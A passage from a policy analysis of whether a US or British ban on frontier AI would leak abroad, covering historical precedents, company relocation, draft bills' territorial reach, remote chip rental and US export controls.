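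A count like this can't show how much Americans would have published without the policy. To estimate that, *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) compared human embryonic stem cell research with research on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. RNA interference research also took off around 1998 with Americans in the lead, but the policy did not affect it. The study tracked how often scientists in the United States and elsewhere built on 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference.

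American stem cell research fell 35% to 40% below the expected level, with most of the shortfall between 2001 and 2003. The recovery came from researchers at elite universities, who found other funding, and from Americans who worked with partners abroad. This is consistent with Furman and colleagues' prediction that scientists with money and connections would find ways around the restriction.

The effect is hard to see over a longer period. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) examined 1,847 papers published up to 2010. American scientists had a 34% share, the same as in RNA interference research and slightly more than in other stem cell research, so Vakili and colleagues concluded that the policy had no significant overall effect.

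Harvard Stem Cell Institute's *The impact of federal policy on global competition in stem cell research* describes a study with a conflicting result, an American share of 36% in embryonic stem cells against 47% in RNA interference. The difference from Vakili and colleagues' result may come partly from how papers were counted. That study assigned each paper to its principal investigator's country, whereas Vakili and colleagues credited every author's country, so international collaboration would hide some of the American decline in their figures.

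There is less dispute that the work moved. Within the United States, it became concentrated in states that funded it, above all California. American scientists coauthored papers with scientists in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with those in restrictive ones. In the other fields, the ratio was 1.5.

The research that the policy targeted, deriving new cell lines, did decline in the United States, and permissive countries did more of it. Vakili and colleagues also cite interviews in which researchers in China, India and Brazil described American reluctance as an opportunity for their own countries. A country that trails in AI might see a leading country's ban the same way.

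The same data also cover ten countries, including Germany, France and Italy, that Vakili and colleagues classed as restrictive. These countries had something closer to a real ban, as they typically made research on human embryonic stem cells illegal. Their scientists produced 25% of the papers on RNA interference but only 11% of those on human embryonic stem cells. The gap was much larger than in the United States, although cultural attitudes may explain both the strict laws and the smaller share of research. Prohibition seems to reduce domestic research more than a funding limit does, but it did not stop the field from growing elsewhere.

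Stem cell research also cost much less than frontier AI. The US government spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem cells in 2005, and private donors seem to have given a similar amount. A handful of philanthropists could therefore replace a missing grant, but few could pay for a frontier training run. However, leading AI companies do not depend on government grants, so limiting those grants would hardly affect them.

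The evidence on collaboration applies better to AI. The American policy had no do-not-assist rule, which would bar a country's people and firms from helping with banned work anywhere in the world. An American could legally contribute to a paper in Singapore that used cell lines ineligible for federal money, as long as someone else paid. An AI ban without such a rule would likewise let people help with banned work abroad.

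### The Montreal Protocol's rules for non-parties

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. National restrictions came first here too, with the United States banning most CFC aerosol sprays in 1978. The governments that wrote the treaty tried more deliberately than most to prevent leakage, because they feared that binding only some countries would encourage CFC producers to set up in the rest.

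Article 4 of the treaty therefore restricts trade with non-parties, the states that have not joined. Parties could not import CFCs from non-parties from 1990, and an amendment banned exports to them from 1993. The parties also agreed to stop importing certain products containing CFCs, including refrigerators and air conditioners. They agreed to discourage the export of CFC technology to non-parties and to give no new subsidies or credits for equipment that would help produce CFCs there. A producer that moved to a non-party would have lost its customers in every country that had joined.

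The rules exempted states that had not joined but could show that they complied anyway. This resembles a comparable-laws condition, which allows exports only to countries with restrictions similar to the exporter's own. The parties also considered banning goods made with CFCs but no longer containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents, but decided that this was impractical. Imported software written with the help of a banned AI model would pose the same difficulty, because it may be impossible to tell from the product how it was made.

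The Montreal Protocol entered into force in 1989, once at least 11 states accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the substances it controls had joined. By 2009 every member of the United Nations belonged to it.

It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the trade rules. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 richer countries agreed to set up a fund to pay their costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the agreement on the fund and shortly before the export ban, so either the fund or the ban could explain the timing. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes, which made joining cheaper each year. The rules may have worked mainly as a threat, since a non-party could gain less by staying out as more countries joined.

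These rules are a limited precedent for AI, mainly because they belonged to a treaty that covered most of the market from its first day. A country acting alone could threaten others with a loss of trade only if it controlled something they needed. Such rules would also be harder to enforce on AI services, which reach customers over a network, than on goods like refrigerators, which customs officers can inspect.

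### Equipment, hosts and suppliers

Leakage was fastest where people could move their equipment and had little to lose by moving it. Bitcoin miners needed a container, a power connection and a few months to relocate. Even a weak restriction can cause leakage where moving is easy. Chen and colleagues found that China's regional carbon markets drove investment to other regions and abroad within about four years, although the carbon price averaged only $5 a tonne.

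Frontier AI falls between these cases in how easily it can move. The chips are light and valuable, but a data centre needs a building, cooling and a lot of electricity, which can take years to arrange. A developer leaving a country with a ban might still find land and power that miners had already secured. Philpot reports that listed mining companies have announced more than $70 billion of contracts for AI and other high-performance computing.

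Miners also needed governments willing to host them, and some governments changed their minds. Kazakhstan's hashrate peaked at 27 EH/s in October 2021. After power cuts that winter, the government raised taxes on miners and pursued unregistered ones, and by mid-2026 the country had dropped out of the top ten. Ethiopia froze new mining permits in 2025, and Norway turned against new mining facilities the same year. AI data centres compete for the same electricity, so some host governments might restrict them too. But a government that wants its own AI industry for strategic reasons would probably tolerate higher power prices than one that merely sells spare electricity to miners.

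China's ban also left it legal to make and sell mining machines in the country, as the manufacturer Canaan pointed out in a Reuters story on GulfBase (2025). Canaan earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024. Miners there could buy new machines openly and run them secretly, often on cheap power in remote provinces, where some local governments had also built more data centres than they could use. An AI ban that outlawed large training runs but still allowed chip sales would invite the same result at home and abroad. A government can prevent this only if its laws cover the suppliers, as US laws do and, to a much smaller extent, British laws do.

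## Moving an AI company out of a country with a ban

A bitcoin miner could leave China with a container of machines, but a frontier AI developer would have to take much more, a good part of which belongs to other companies. The most detailed case that such a move would fail is *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control advanced AI. It covers any American company unhappy enough to leave, whether because of a ban, other strict regulation or political pressure.

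### What the company would need to take

Redwood Research argues that a company would have to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property to escape American control completely. If it left but kept renting computers from an American cloud provider, the US government could still stop its work through the provider.

The chips would be the hardest thing to move. A frontier company would need to move millions, while smugglers often work in batches of a few thousand. Moving one million chips in batches of 5,000 would take 200 shipments, all from data centres the government can easily watch. Many of the chips also belong to Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which have almost all their AI data centres in the United States and would have to agree to the move.

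Model weights are far easier to move. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send abroad in about 13 minutes. Redwood Research argues that this would be illegal and that officials would probably notice, since a highly capable model that appeared without a long training run would look suspicious. By then the copy would already be abroad. One reader of the essay doubted that export rules currently cover model weights. If they do not, the government would need to issue a new rule or an emergency order before the transfer.

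The essay argues that hundreds or thousands of staff cannot leave the country together in secret, so officials would have time to secure everything else. Individual employees can still resign and emigrate, and the essay does not suggest that the government could stop them.

A company that defied Washington would also lose its American investors and bank accounts. Every international bank that wants to do business in the United States would have to turn it away, which would make it hard even to pay salaries. Another reader thought the loss of investors alone would be enough to deter a company, citing Crunchbase figures for 2025 that show venture capital investment of $340 billion in the United States and $58 billion in Europe. A government that badly wanted a frontier developer could fund one itself, but few could afford to for long.

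Finally, the company would need cloud providers, shipping companies, banks and advisers to help it leave. These firms would face legal trouble of their own if they helped, so the company would have to move nearly everything alone.

### The powers Washington already has

The Export Administration Regulations restrict which goods and technologies can leave the United States. They already cover AI chips, and the president can change what they cover. Physically taking a controlled item out of the country counts as an export, even when a company is shipping its own chips to its own building abroad and no sale takes place. Redwood Research concludes that the president could forbid such shipments, and notes that earlier administrations used the same regulations to restrict exports to the Chinese company Huawei.

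A second law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, applies even if the chips stay behind. It lets the president freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest, provided there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. A company that relocates almost certainly has to deal with foreigners, such as a landlord, a bank or a new shareholder. The president could therefore use the law to block transfers of money, equipment and model weights.

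The act's requirement that the threat come from abroad looks like a weak point, because here an American company's own decision would create the threat. Redwood Research expects frontier AI outside American control to meet the requirement, since past interpretations have been broad. Courts do limit the act, and President Trump lost a case over tariffs he had imposed under it. The essay argues that this ruling does not apply to a freeze, because tariffs are taxes and a freeze is an outright restriction. The distinction is reasonable, but no court has ruled on a freeze meant to keep an AI company in the country.

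If the company abandoned its American chips and built new data centres abroad, it would still need to buy chips. The US government could threaten to cut off chip manufacturers from American equipment and software if they supplied the company, so it would have to find an entirely new supply chain.

The president can use all these powers without asking Congress, and violating either law can lead to prison. Nationalising the company would be harder because, according to Redwood Research, a president needs the consent of Congress to seize private property, and the parts of the Defense Production Act that would have allowed it have expired. The essay concludes that AI companies cannot credibly threaten to leave, a threat they have used before to resist regulation.

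Moving to an ally might not help either. The United States has threatened allies to make them enforce chip restrictions against China. It has also used secondary sanctions, which punish foreigners for dealing with a sanctioned country, to make European companies comply with its sanctions on Iran. Against an AI company, it could limit the diplomatic damage by prosecuting only the company's leaders and cutting off specific American services. One reader argued that a company would have nowhere to go anyway, because every country outside the United States, China and the European Union is too poor to host a frontier company or too dependent on one of the three. Others suggested Canada and Saudi Arabia. Both could probably find the money and electricity, but they would also depend on American chips.

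### Why a president might let a company go

A president is not obliged to use these powers, but Redwood Research believes that one would, mainly because the US government wants to stay ahead in AI. The White House called AI dominance a "national security imperative" in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, and that dominance would suffer if a leading company left. The essay compares such a departure to the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada.

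A ban weakens this reasoning, because a company that can't train frontier models at home no longer does much for the American lead by staying. Roll Call reported that Trump has said the United States leads China "by a lot" and will keep it that way. If Congress imposed a ban on a president with that view, he might rather see the company continue in a friendly country, with American shareholders, than watch a Chinese competitor catch up. He might also choose not to enforce the ban, in which case the company wouldn't need to move.

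A president who supported the ban would have a different reason to block the move: the company would otherwise continue the banned work elsewhere. Such a president is also more likely to have signed the ban. But the ban could outlast that presidency, and a successor could reverse an export rule or lift a freeze without repealing the ban.

Some readers argued that Washington is less strict than the essay assumes, because it allows Nvidia to sell chips to China and supports large American-equipped data centres in the Middle East. Redwood Research sees three differences between exporting chips and letting an AI developer leave. American chip companies keep the profits from exports, whereas a departing developer would take some profit with it. Officials can defend exports as a way to make other countries rely on American technology. They can also stop exports later, but can hardly force a company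 to come back.

The last of these is the most convincing. The other two depend on the terms of the move, because a developer that moved to the Gulf with its American investors and chips would still earn money for Americans and use American technology. Congress could make all this matter less by writing the ban so that it requires the exit controls. Sanders and Casar's official summary mentions export controls only as a way to prevent superintelligence abroad.

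### Slow moves and fresh starts

A sudden departure is the easiest kind to block because everybody would see it. A company could instead put each new data centre abroad, hire there, and let its American operations shrink. Redwood Research expects a substantial backlash against this too, and notes that the company would still find it hard to do without American banks and cloud providers. But the government has rescinded the rule that dealt with slow moves most directly, a Biden administration requirement that companies keep at least half their compute in the United States.

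One reader argued that the location of today's chips will hardly matter after two years, and that where companies install new ones will matter more. At recent growth rates this is right, so the ban on taking chips out of the country matters less and pressure on chip manufacturers matters more. That pressure works only if officials know who is buying the chips. A company could also build up its foreign sites now, while frontier training is still legal everywhere.

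A foreign affiliate, a company abroad that the developer wholly or partly owns, raises a similar problem. It can buy chips that never entered the United States and hire people who never worked there. The US government can put pressure on an American parent while it owns the affiliate, but the parent could sell the affiliate to foreign investors, along with a licence to use the parent's models. The president could block that sale as a transaction with foreigners if officials recognised its purpose in time. After the sale, the government could only impose sanctions or put pressure on the affiliate's suppliers.

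Founders could also leave their company behind and start again abroad. Redwood Research accepts that its measures probably would not stop people from leaving with their private money. It argues that those who left would lose their competitive position unless they were already far ahead, because what they remembered would not be enough to compete with the companies that stayed.

Founders who moved abroad would find it easier to catch up under a ban than if other companies kept going, because the frontier would have stopped moving, at least in the United States. They would compete mainly with developers in other countries. A rich founder might be able to afford the final training run. Renting 100,000 H100-equivalents for the 29 days needed to reach 10^26 operations would cost about $210 million, assuming $3 per chip per hour. Experiments, failed runs and salaries would multiply that cost, and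 the founders would still need a supplier willing to rent them the chips.

People already leave American AI companies for foreign competitors without a ban. The founders of the French developer Mistral and many of its employees used to work at Meta and Google DeepMind, and the company buys American chips without objections from the US government. In response to this example, the essay's author argued that a mass exodus would provoke a stronger political response than a trickle of people. That is plausible, but a trickle might be enough if the right people left.

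### Leaving Britain

Most of these obstacles are specific to leaving the United States. Britain can also restrict exports and freeze assets, but it has perhaps 1% of the world's compute. Chip manufacturers and international banks depend on Britain much less than on the United States, so British ministers could not expect them to cut off a company that left.

Some of the work could leave the country without a company moving. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company, Alphabet, is American. After a British ban, Alphabet could give the frontier projects to its staff in California and offer the London researchers jobs there. An independent British developer could get the same result by selling itself to a foreign company.

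One reader of the essay objected that a developer does not need to own data centres, and could move to Europe while still using American ones. This would work well for escaping a British ban, but not an American one, because the computers would still be under American law. The American government could help Britain by barring such companies from American data centres, but it has little reason to do so if it wants to win an AI race.

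Redwood Research's argument therefore applies most strongly to a ban in the United States, where most of the leading companies and most of the compute are. In Britain, the text of the ban may be all that prevents a developer from working on a legal project abroad.

### What the American bill could reach abroad

Under the American bill as introduced, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The bill's sponsors have said that today's models can automate such research, so Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies already have.

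If so, a company could not comply just by giving up its next model. It would also lose much of its existing business, which gives it more reason to leave. Casar has since spoken of a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. A narrower law like this might let companies keep more of their business at home, so they would have more to lose by leaving.

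The ban on funding could matter most for a project abroad. An American investor who paid for a new laboratory in another country might violate the ban without building anything. The criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, so prosecutors would not always have to show that the investor intended to break the law.

The bill may not apply to work done in another country, because American courts presume that a federal law applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. General words such as "no person" are usually not clear enough. In 2010, for example, the Supreme Court held that the main law against securities fraud did not cover shares bought on foreign stock exchanges. The presumption gives less protection to someone who does part of the work in the United States, such as an investor who sends money from New York or an executive in San Francisco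 who orders a transfer of model weights.

Congress can avoid the problem by naming the people and places that a law covers. For example, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, a Senate bill, would prohibit "United States persons" from advancing AI capabilities within China. It would not affect an American who did the same work in Canada. A do-not-assist rule would need similar wording without the limit to one country.

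The summary by Sanders and Casar does not specify whether the prohibitions apply abroad, but it includes penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" them. Sending staff and model weights to another country to continue a banned project sounds like circumvention. The company's lawyers could answer that work elsewhere complies with a ban that applies only in the United States. Prosecutors would have a better case if the company planned the move at home after the law took effect than if it had left a year earlier.

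The penalties would also lose much of their force once the company had left. The "corporate death penalty" could dissolve the American company, but not a successor registered abroad. Individuals would face prison if they returned. If they stayed away, the United States would have to request their extradition, and extradition treaties generally require the conduct to be a crime in both countries. As long as only the United States had a ban, the conduct would not be a crime in the host country. If a second country adopted a similar ban, companies could not escape the ban by moving there, and extradition from that country would become possible.

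### What the British draft could reach abroad

Clause 38 of the British draft explicitly limits offences to activities that take place in the United Kingdom and excludes those "carried out wholly outside the United Kingdom". Activities count as taking place in the country if a "substantial part" of their technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place there. The draft also covers anyone who directs, controls or materially influences the British work, and a court could infer that role from decisions about funding, staff, compute or technical goals.

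These rules would probably apply as follows:

| Arrangement | Offence under the British draft? |
|---|---|
| An American parent company directs banned work at its London laboratory | Yes, and the parent can be liable too |
| A London team designs and manages a training run on computers in Norway | Probably, if its share of the steps is "substantial" |
| A team in Canada consults one researcher in London now and then | Probably not |
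| A London developer moves its team, management and computing to Canada | No |
| A British investor funds a laboratory that works entirely in Canada | Probably not |

The draft therefore covers foreign companies that direct work in Britain, but not British citizens and companies that do the same work abroad. One clause makes individuals liable for taking part in someone else's offence, but it does not apply if the foreign project is not an offence. A London lawyer who set up a laboratory in Canada would apparently not be liable.

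The draft sets fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, but foreign revenue affects only the size of the fine. A company with a turnover of £10 billion in the year before the offence could have to pay £1 billion, plus up to about £1.4 million for each day that the offence continued, but it would owe nothing if it did the work entirely abroad. A British subsidiary with a turnover of £50 million would face a maximum of £18 million, unless prosecutors could show that its parent was also liable. These fines give a multinational that wants to continue banned work in London a good reason to move that work elsewhere.

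One provision in ControlAI's draft might stop a company from moving abroad. If an AI system's precursor skills reach or approach a level that poses a material risk to national security, ministers can issue an emergency direction to its developer, even if the developer has broken no law. The direction can require any steps that ministers consider necessary and proportionate, which could plausibly include not sending the model weights abroad. It can last up to six months, and ministers can renew it. Disobeying it could lead to up to two years in prison.

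But this power would take effect on the same day as the ban, three months after the bill became law. Until then, the draft would give ministers no way to stop a developer from leaving, and the developer could already have spent the months of parliamentary debate preparing.

The draft would require ministers to cover "cross-border enforcement and evasion risks" in their yearly report to Parliament and to plan for the possibility that somebody builds superintelligence outside the United Kingdom. They could not prosecute a London company that moved abroad and tried to build it there. They would have a better chance against a company that moved only its computing and kept its researchers in London, although a court would first have to decide how much of a training run takes place where the staff are and how much where the chips are.

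## Using chips in another country

A developer in London could train a model in Norway without sending anybody there. Remote access means using chips in another country over a network, usually by renting them from the data centre's operator. The developer uploads its code and training data, and its engineers start the run, monitor it and fix faults from London. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. That much text takes up roughly 60 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in about 13 hours. When the run ends, the engineers can download the model's weights, or leave them in Norway and let customers use the model over the internet.

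A country with a ban can prosecute researchers who live there, provided its law covers work they run on chips abroad. It can also inspect data centres within its borders. But if a developer in one permissive country rents chips in another, the country with the ban can do neither, and can only try to influence who gets chips.

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to limit AI training in China by restricting exports of advanced AI chips. These controls are the best existing test of whether one country can limit AI training in another. They differ from a ban in that the Chinese government never told its companies to stop training, so the companies did not risk punishment at home for it.

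### Chinese developers in Southeast Asia

By late 2025, Chinese companies including Alibaba and TikTok's owner ByteDance were training their latest language models in data centres across Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report in The Irish Times, *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Two people with direct knowledge said offshore training had increased steadily since April 2025, when the Trump administration moved to restrict sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold only in China. Chinese demand had fuelled a data centre boom in Singapore and Malaysia, where many of the new sites had the same kind of high-end Nvidia chips that large American companies use. Chinese companies were also expanding their access to data centres in the Middle East.

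They typically leased data centres that non-Chinese companies owned and operated. One operator in Singapore called this "an obvious choice", because the most advanced models need the best chips and the arrangement was legal.

Some work stayed in China. Companies are not allowed to take private data out of the country, so a model that uses a Chinese client's own data has to be trained there. DeepSeek trained its models there, on Nvidia chips it had bought before the export bans, and worked with Huawei engineers on Chinese replacements. Companies increasingly used Chinese chips to run finished models. The work they moved abroad was mainly large-scale training, which is what an AI ban would target.

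The Financial Times did not say how many chips were involved, so the leakage rate is unknown. The episode shows that large companies can shift training abroad within months if another country already has suitable data centres. It is weaker evidence of how many would do so at the risk of prosecution at home, which British developers would probably face under ControlAI's draft.

### Why renting was legal until November 2026

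American export law mainly restricts the movement of goods, software and technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, decided in 2009 that its rules did not cover supplying computing power over the cloud. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). When a Chinese company used a chip in Malaysia over the internet, no export to China took place because the chip stayed in Malaysia.

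Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips go to a third country. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated this in May. Alibaba's suppliers therefore needed a licence to equip its own data centre in Singapore with these chips, but Alibaba could rent a data centre from a Singaporean company.

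In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the diffusion rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for 18 allies and partners and for approved data centre operators. It also created the first export control on the weights of certain advanced models. By controlling how many chips reached countries such as Malaysia, the rule would have limited how much computing power Chinese companies could rent there.

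The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted that exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025. That month, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Renting therefore remained legal throughout. The 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies stayed in force, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

The US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, eeNews Europe reported. The bill would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items, but leave it to decide which items and countries to cover. The Senate had not voted on the bill by the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

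The Senate version is narrower. It covers people and companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the office of Senator McCormick (2025), one of its sponsors. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version also defines cloud services too narrowly.

### The November rule

BIS acted before the Senate did. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if they know it will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs a licence too. Following an executive order, the rule calls all artificial intelligence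 "super intelligence".

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would take about 38 days to reach the MIRI cap of 10^24 operations, and a little over a year to reach 10^25. The limit is low enough to stop a Chinese company from renting a frontier-sized cluster at one site, but the company could stay under it and still exceed the MIRI cap.

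A company could try to stay below the limit by renting a few hundred chips at each of many sites. The rule counts data centres that share work over a network as a single system. This should cover most attempts to use such chips for one training run, but officials would still have to discover that the sites were connected.

BIS also now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. American companies are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, which *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly. BIS says it may impose import restrictions or tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

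The table applies these rules to some typical arrangements.

| Arrangement | Does it need an American licence? |
|---|---|
| A Chinese company buys H100s for its own data centre in Malaysia | Yes, since November 2023 |
| A Malaysian operator rents 5,000 H100s to a Chinese company | Yes, since November 2026 |
| A Malaysian operator rents 500 H100s to a Chinese company | Not for the rental, but new chips for the site need one |
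| A Chinese company rents H100s inside the United States | Apparently not under this rule |
| An American company installs H100s in its own data centre in Malaysia | No, if it meets the reporting requirements |
| A British or American developer rents 50,000 H100s in Norway | No |

The last two rows show why the rule would do little to support an AI ban. The rule restricts customers by where they are headquartered, because its purpose is to keep computing power from China. After an American ban, the developers most likely to train abroad would be American, and the rule exempts them. The Remote Access Security Act would not fill this gap, since it covers only access by foreigners. The monthly reports could still help, because officials could use them to see how many chips American companies were installing in the five countries.

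Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, addresses renting inside the United States. Two members of the House introduced it in June 2026. *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), from Congressman Gottheimer's office, describes the problem as Chinese companies renting restricted chips through American cloud providers. But the bill would only let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS.

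The November rule has weak points even against China. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shoppers and social media users see. These systems can run on the same kinds of chips as language models, so an operator would need to know what its customer is computing as well as who the customer is. Data centres that already served Chinese companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to keep serving them. BIS will decide case by case, so nobody yet knows how many will get one.

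The rule's legal basis may also be challenged. Existing law lets BIS control exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and the bill in Congress would add remote access as a separate power. BIS has instead attached the restriction to the chips. An operator that bought its chips years ago and has only signed a new customer might argue that it has transferred nothing. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of the rule's claims about whether earlier arrangements were legal are contestable.

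### Smuggled chips

Other chips have reached China illegally. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Epoch AI's estimate of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents covers all years through 2025 and uses a different unit, so comparing the two does not show how fast smuggling grew. Both ranges are wide because researchers have to infer the totals from indirect evidence.

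Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 is only about 4% of the world's AI compute. Even the low estimate would be enough to reach 10^26 operations in ten days if one developer could use all the chips together, but they probably have many owners. A batch of 5,000 H100s, typical of the larger smuggling operations, would take about two months to reach 10^25 operations and 19 months to reach 10^26.

The United States built up these controls over several years and aimed them mainly at China, yet Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips still make up about a third of Chinese compute. Enforcing an AI ban would require monitoring many more destinations. However, some smuggling is profitable only because Chinese buyers have few legal alternatives, and buyers in a country where chip imports remain legal would not need smugglers.

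Officials can also find it hard to tell smuggling from renting. Stan reports that they suspect Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, of passing on Nvidia chips. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes a suspicion that the company sold remote access to Chinese companies. An inspector could check for missing chips by counting those in the building, but would need the operator's customer records to find out who had been using them.

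### Why a few countries can control the supply

A modern AI chip passes through several companies, and at some stages buyers have almost no choice of supplier. A design company, usually Nvidia, plans the circuits, and a factory called a foundry prints them onto silicon. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese foundry TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three plants can run the manufacturing process used for most AI chips.

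A foundry needs machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep up with it. Two or three companies dominate that market, led by SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. Another factory joins the memory and processor in one package, and a manufacturer builds the packages into servers.

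This concentration gives governments influence over data centres they could never inspect. The United States exerts this influence through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to certain foreign goods made with American technology, software or equipment. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a customer in Dubai may therefore need a US licence, even though it never enters the United States. The November rule kept this worldwide reach. It also covers controlled American chips inside foreign-made servers, however small their share of the server's value.

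Controls on new chips become effective quickly, because companies have not yet installed most of the chips they will use in two years. But existing chips will keep working, and a country cut off from new ones might already have enough for a frontier training run.

Britain could do much less than the United States to limit the supply of chips abroad. Arm, based in Cambridge, designs processor cores that Nvidia uses in some of its AI servers, but other processors can do the same job. Britain would need help from the American, Dutch, South Korean or Taiwanese government to enforce a ban this way. Even the United States needs cooperation, because a foundry or equipment maker that can replace American technology has less reason to obey American rules. China is building its own supply chain to make itself less subject to those rules.

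### The export ban in S. 4214

In March 2026, Sanders proposed using this leverage against countries with weaker AI laws. Section 4 of S. 4214, his U.S. Senate bill for a moratorium on data centres, would require the Secretary of Commerce to ban exports of computing hardware for AI use to any country without comparable laws. The ban would start on the day the bill became law. It would cover chips and products that contain them, including servers, storage and networking equipment, if the buyer wants them for an AI data centre or for training or deploying AI models "at scale". The bill does not define "at scale" and provides no licences or waivers.

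A country could keep buying only if its laws were comparable to those in section 3(b)(1), which lists what Congress would have to pass before ending the moratorium at home. Those laws would have to ensure that:

- the government reviews and approves AI products before their release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten workers' well-being, privacy, civil rights or the future of humanity
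- policies prevent job losses from AI, and AI companies share their wealth with the public
- new data centres do not raise energy bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, local communities can reject them, and the jobs they create are union jobs with strong labour standards

The United States has not passed this package, so the Commerce Department would have to compare foreign laws with American laws that do not yet exist. None of the conditions sets a limit on training or mentions superintelligence. Britain could adopt ControlAI's bill and still fail the test because of its rules on energy bills or union jobs. Another country could pass the test while letting a developer train the world's largest model, as long as the developer did not release it without approval.

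A Gulf state such as the United Arab Emirates would fail the bill's conditions, because it does not allow trade unions and so could not guarantee union jobs in its data centres. It would immediately lose access to new American hardware. American companies with data centres there would lose access too, because the bill, unlike the November rule, does not exempt them. This would make it much harder for an American developer to leave the United States gradually by putting each new data centre abroad.

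Most allies would probably fail too. The European Union's AI Act does not require governments to approve most AI products before release, and many European countries subsidise technology projects. "Comparable" is undefined, so a Secretary of Commerce could accept a rough resemblance or refuse almost every country. Under a strict reading, section 4 would be close to a worldwide export ban, which would slow frontier development abroad. But it would give other governments little reason to ban superintelligence themselves, because doing so would not restore their supply of chips.

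Owners outside the United States could mostly keep using the chips they have. But section 4 also covers transfers within a foreign country, which American law defines as a change in an item's use or user. The Commerce Department could therefore object if an operator sold its chips to an AI developer, or moved them from weather forecasting to AI training. The practical effect would be to prevent growth in foreign compute. At 3.3-fold a year, it would otherwise rise from 4.8 million H100-equivalents to about 52 million in two years.

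Section 4 does not mention rented access. The moratorium applies to building and upgrading data centres, so existing ones could keep operating. An American developer could therefore rent chips already in the Gulf, and a Gulf developer could rent chips in Virginia. Signing a new tenant might count as a change of user, but BIS took the opposite view of cloud services for many years. The separate pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act should stop large training runs inside the United States, whoever rents the chips, but it would not clearly cover a foreign developer using a foreign data centre.

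Chinese-made chips would largely escape control as well. The foreign direct product rule may legally cover some of them. In May 2025, Commerce warned that using certain Huawei AI chips anywhere could violate American export law, because they had probably been designed or made with American technology. But Commerce cannot stop a Chinese factory from selling to a Chinese developer. It could threaten buyers in other countries with penalties, though a buyer that had already lost access to American chips would have less to lose. The bill also leaves out chipmaking machines, because they are not used to train AI. Other American and Dutch rules restrict sales of those machines, mainly to China.

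Congress could fix several of these problems with small changes to the bill. The bill could compare foreign laws with the ban on superintelligence instead of the list in section 3(b)(1), and it could also cover rented access and chipmaking equipment. Countries would then know exactly which law they had to pass to buy American chips. They might still doubt that Washington would honour the offer once they had given up frontier development.

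### Chip monitoring under a treaty

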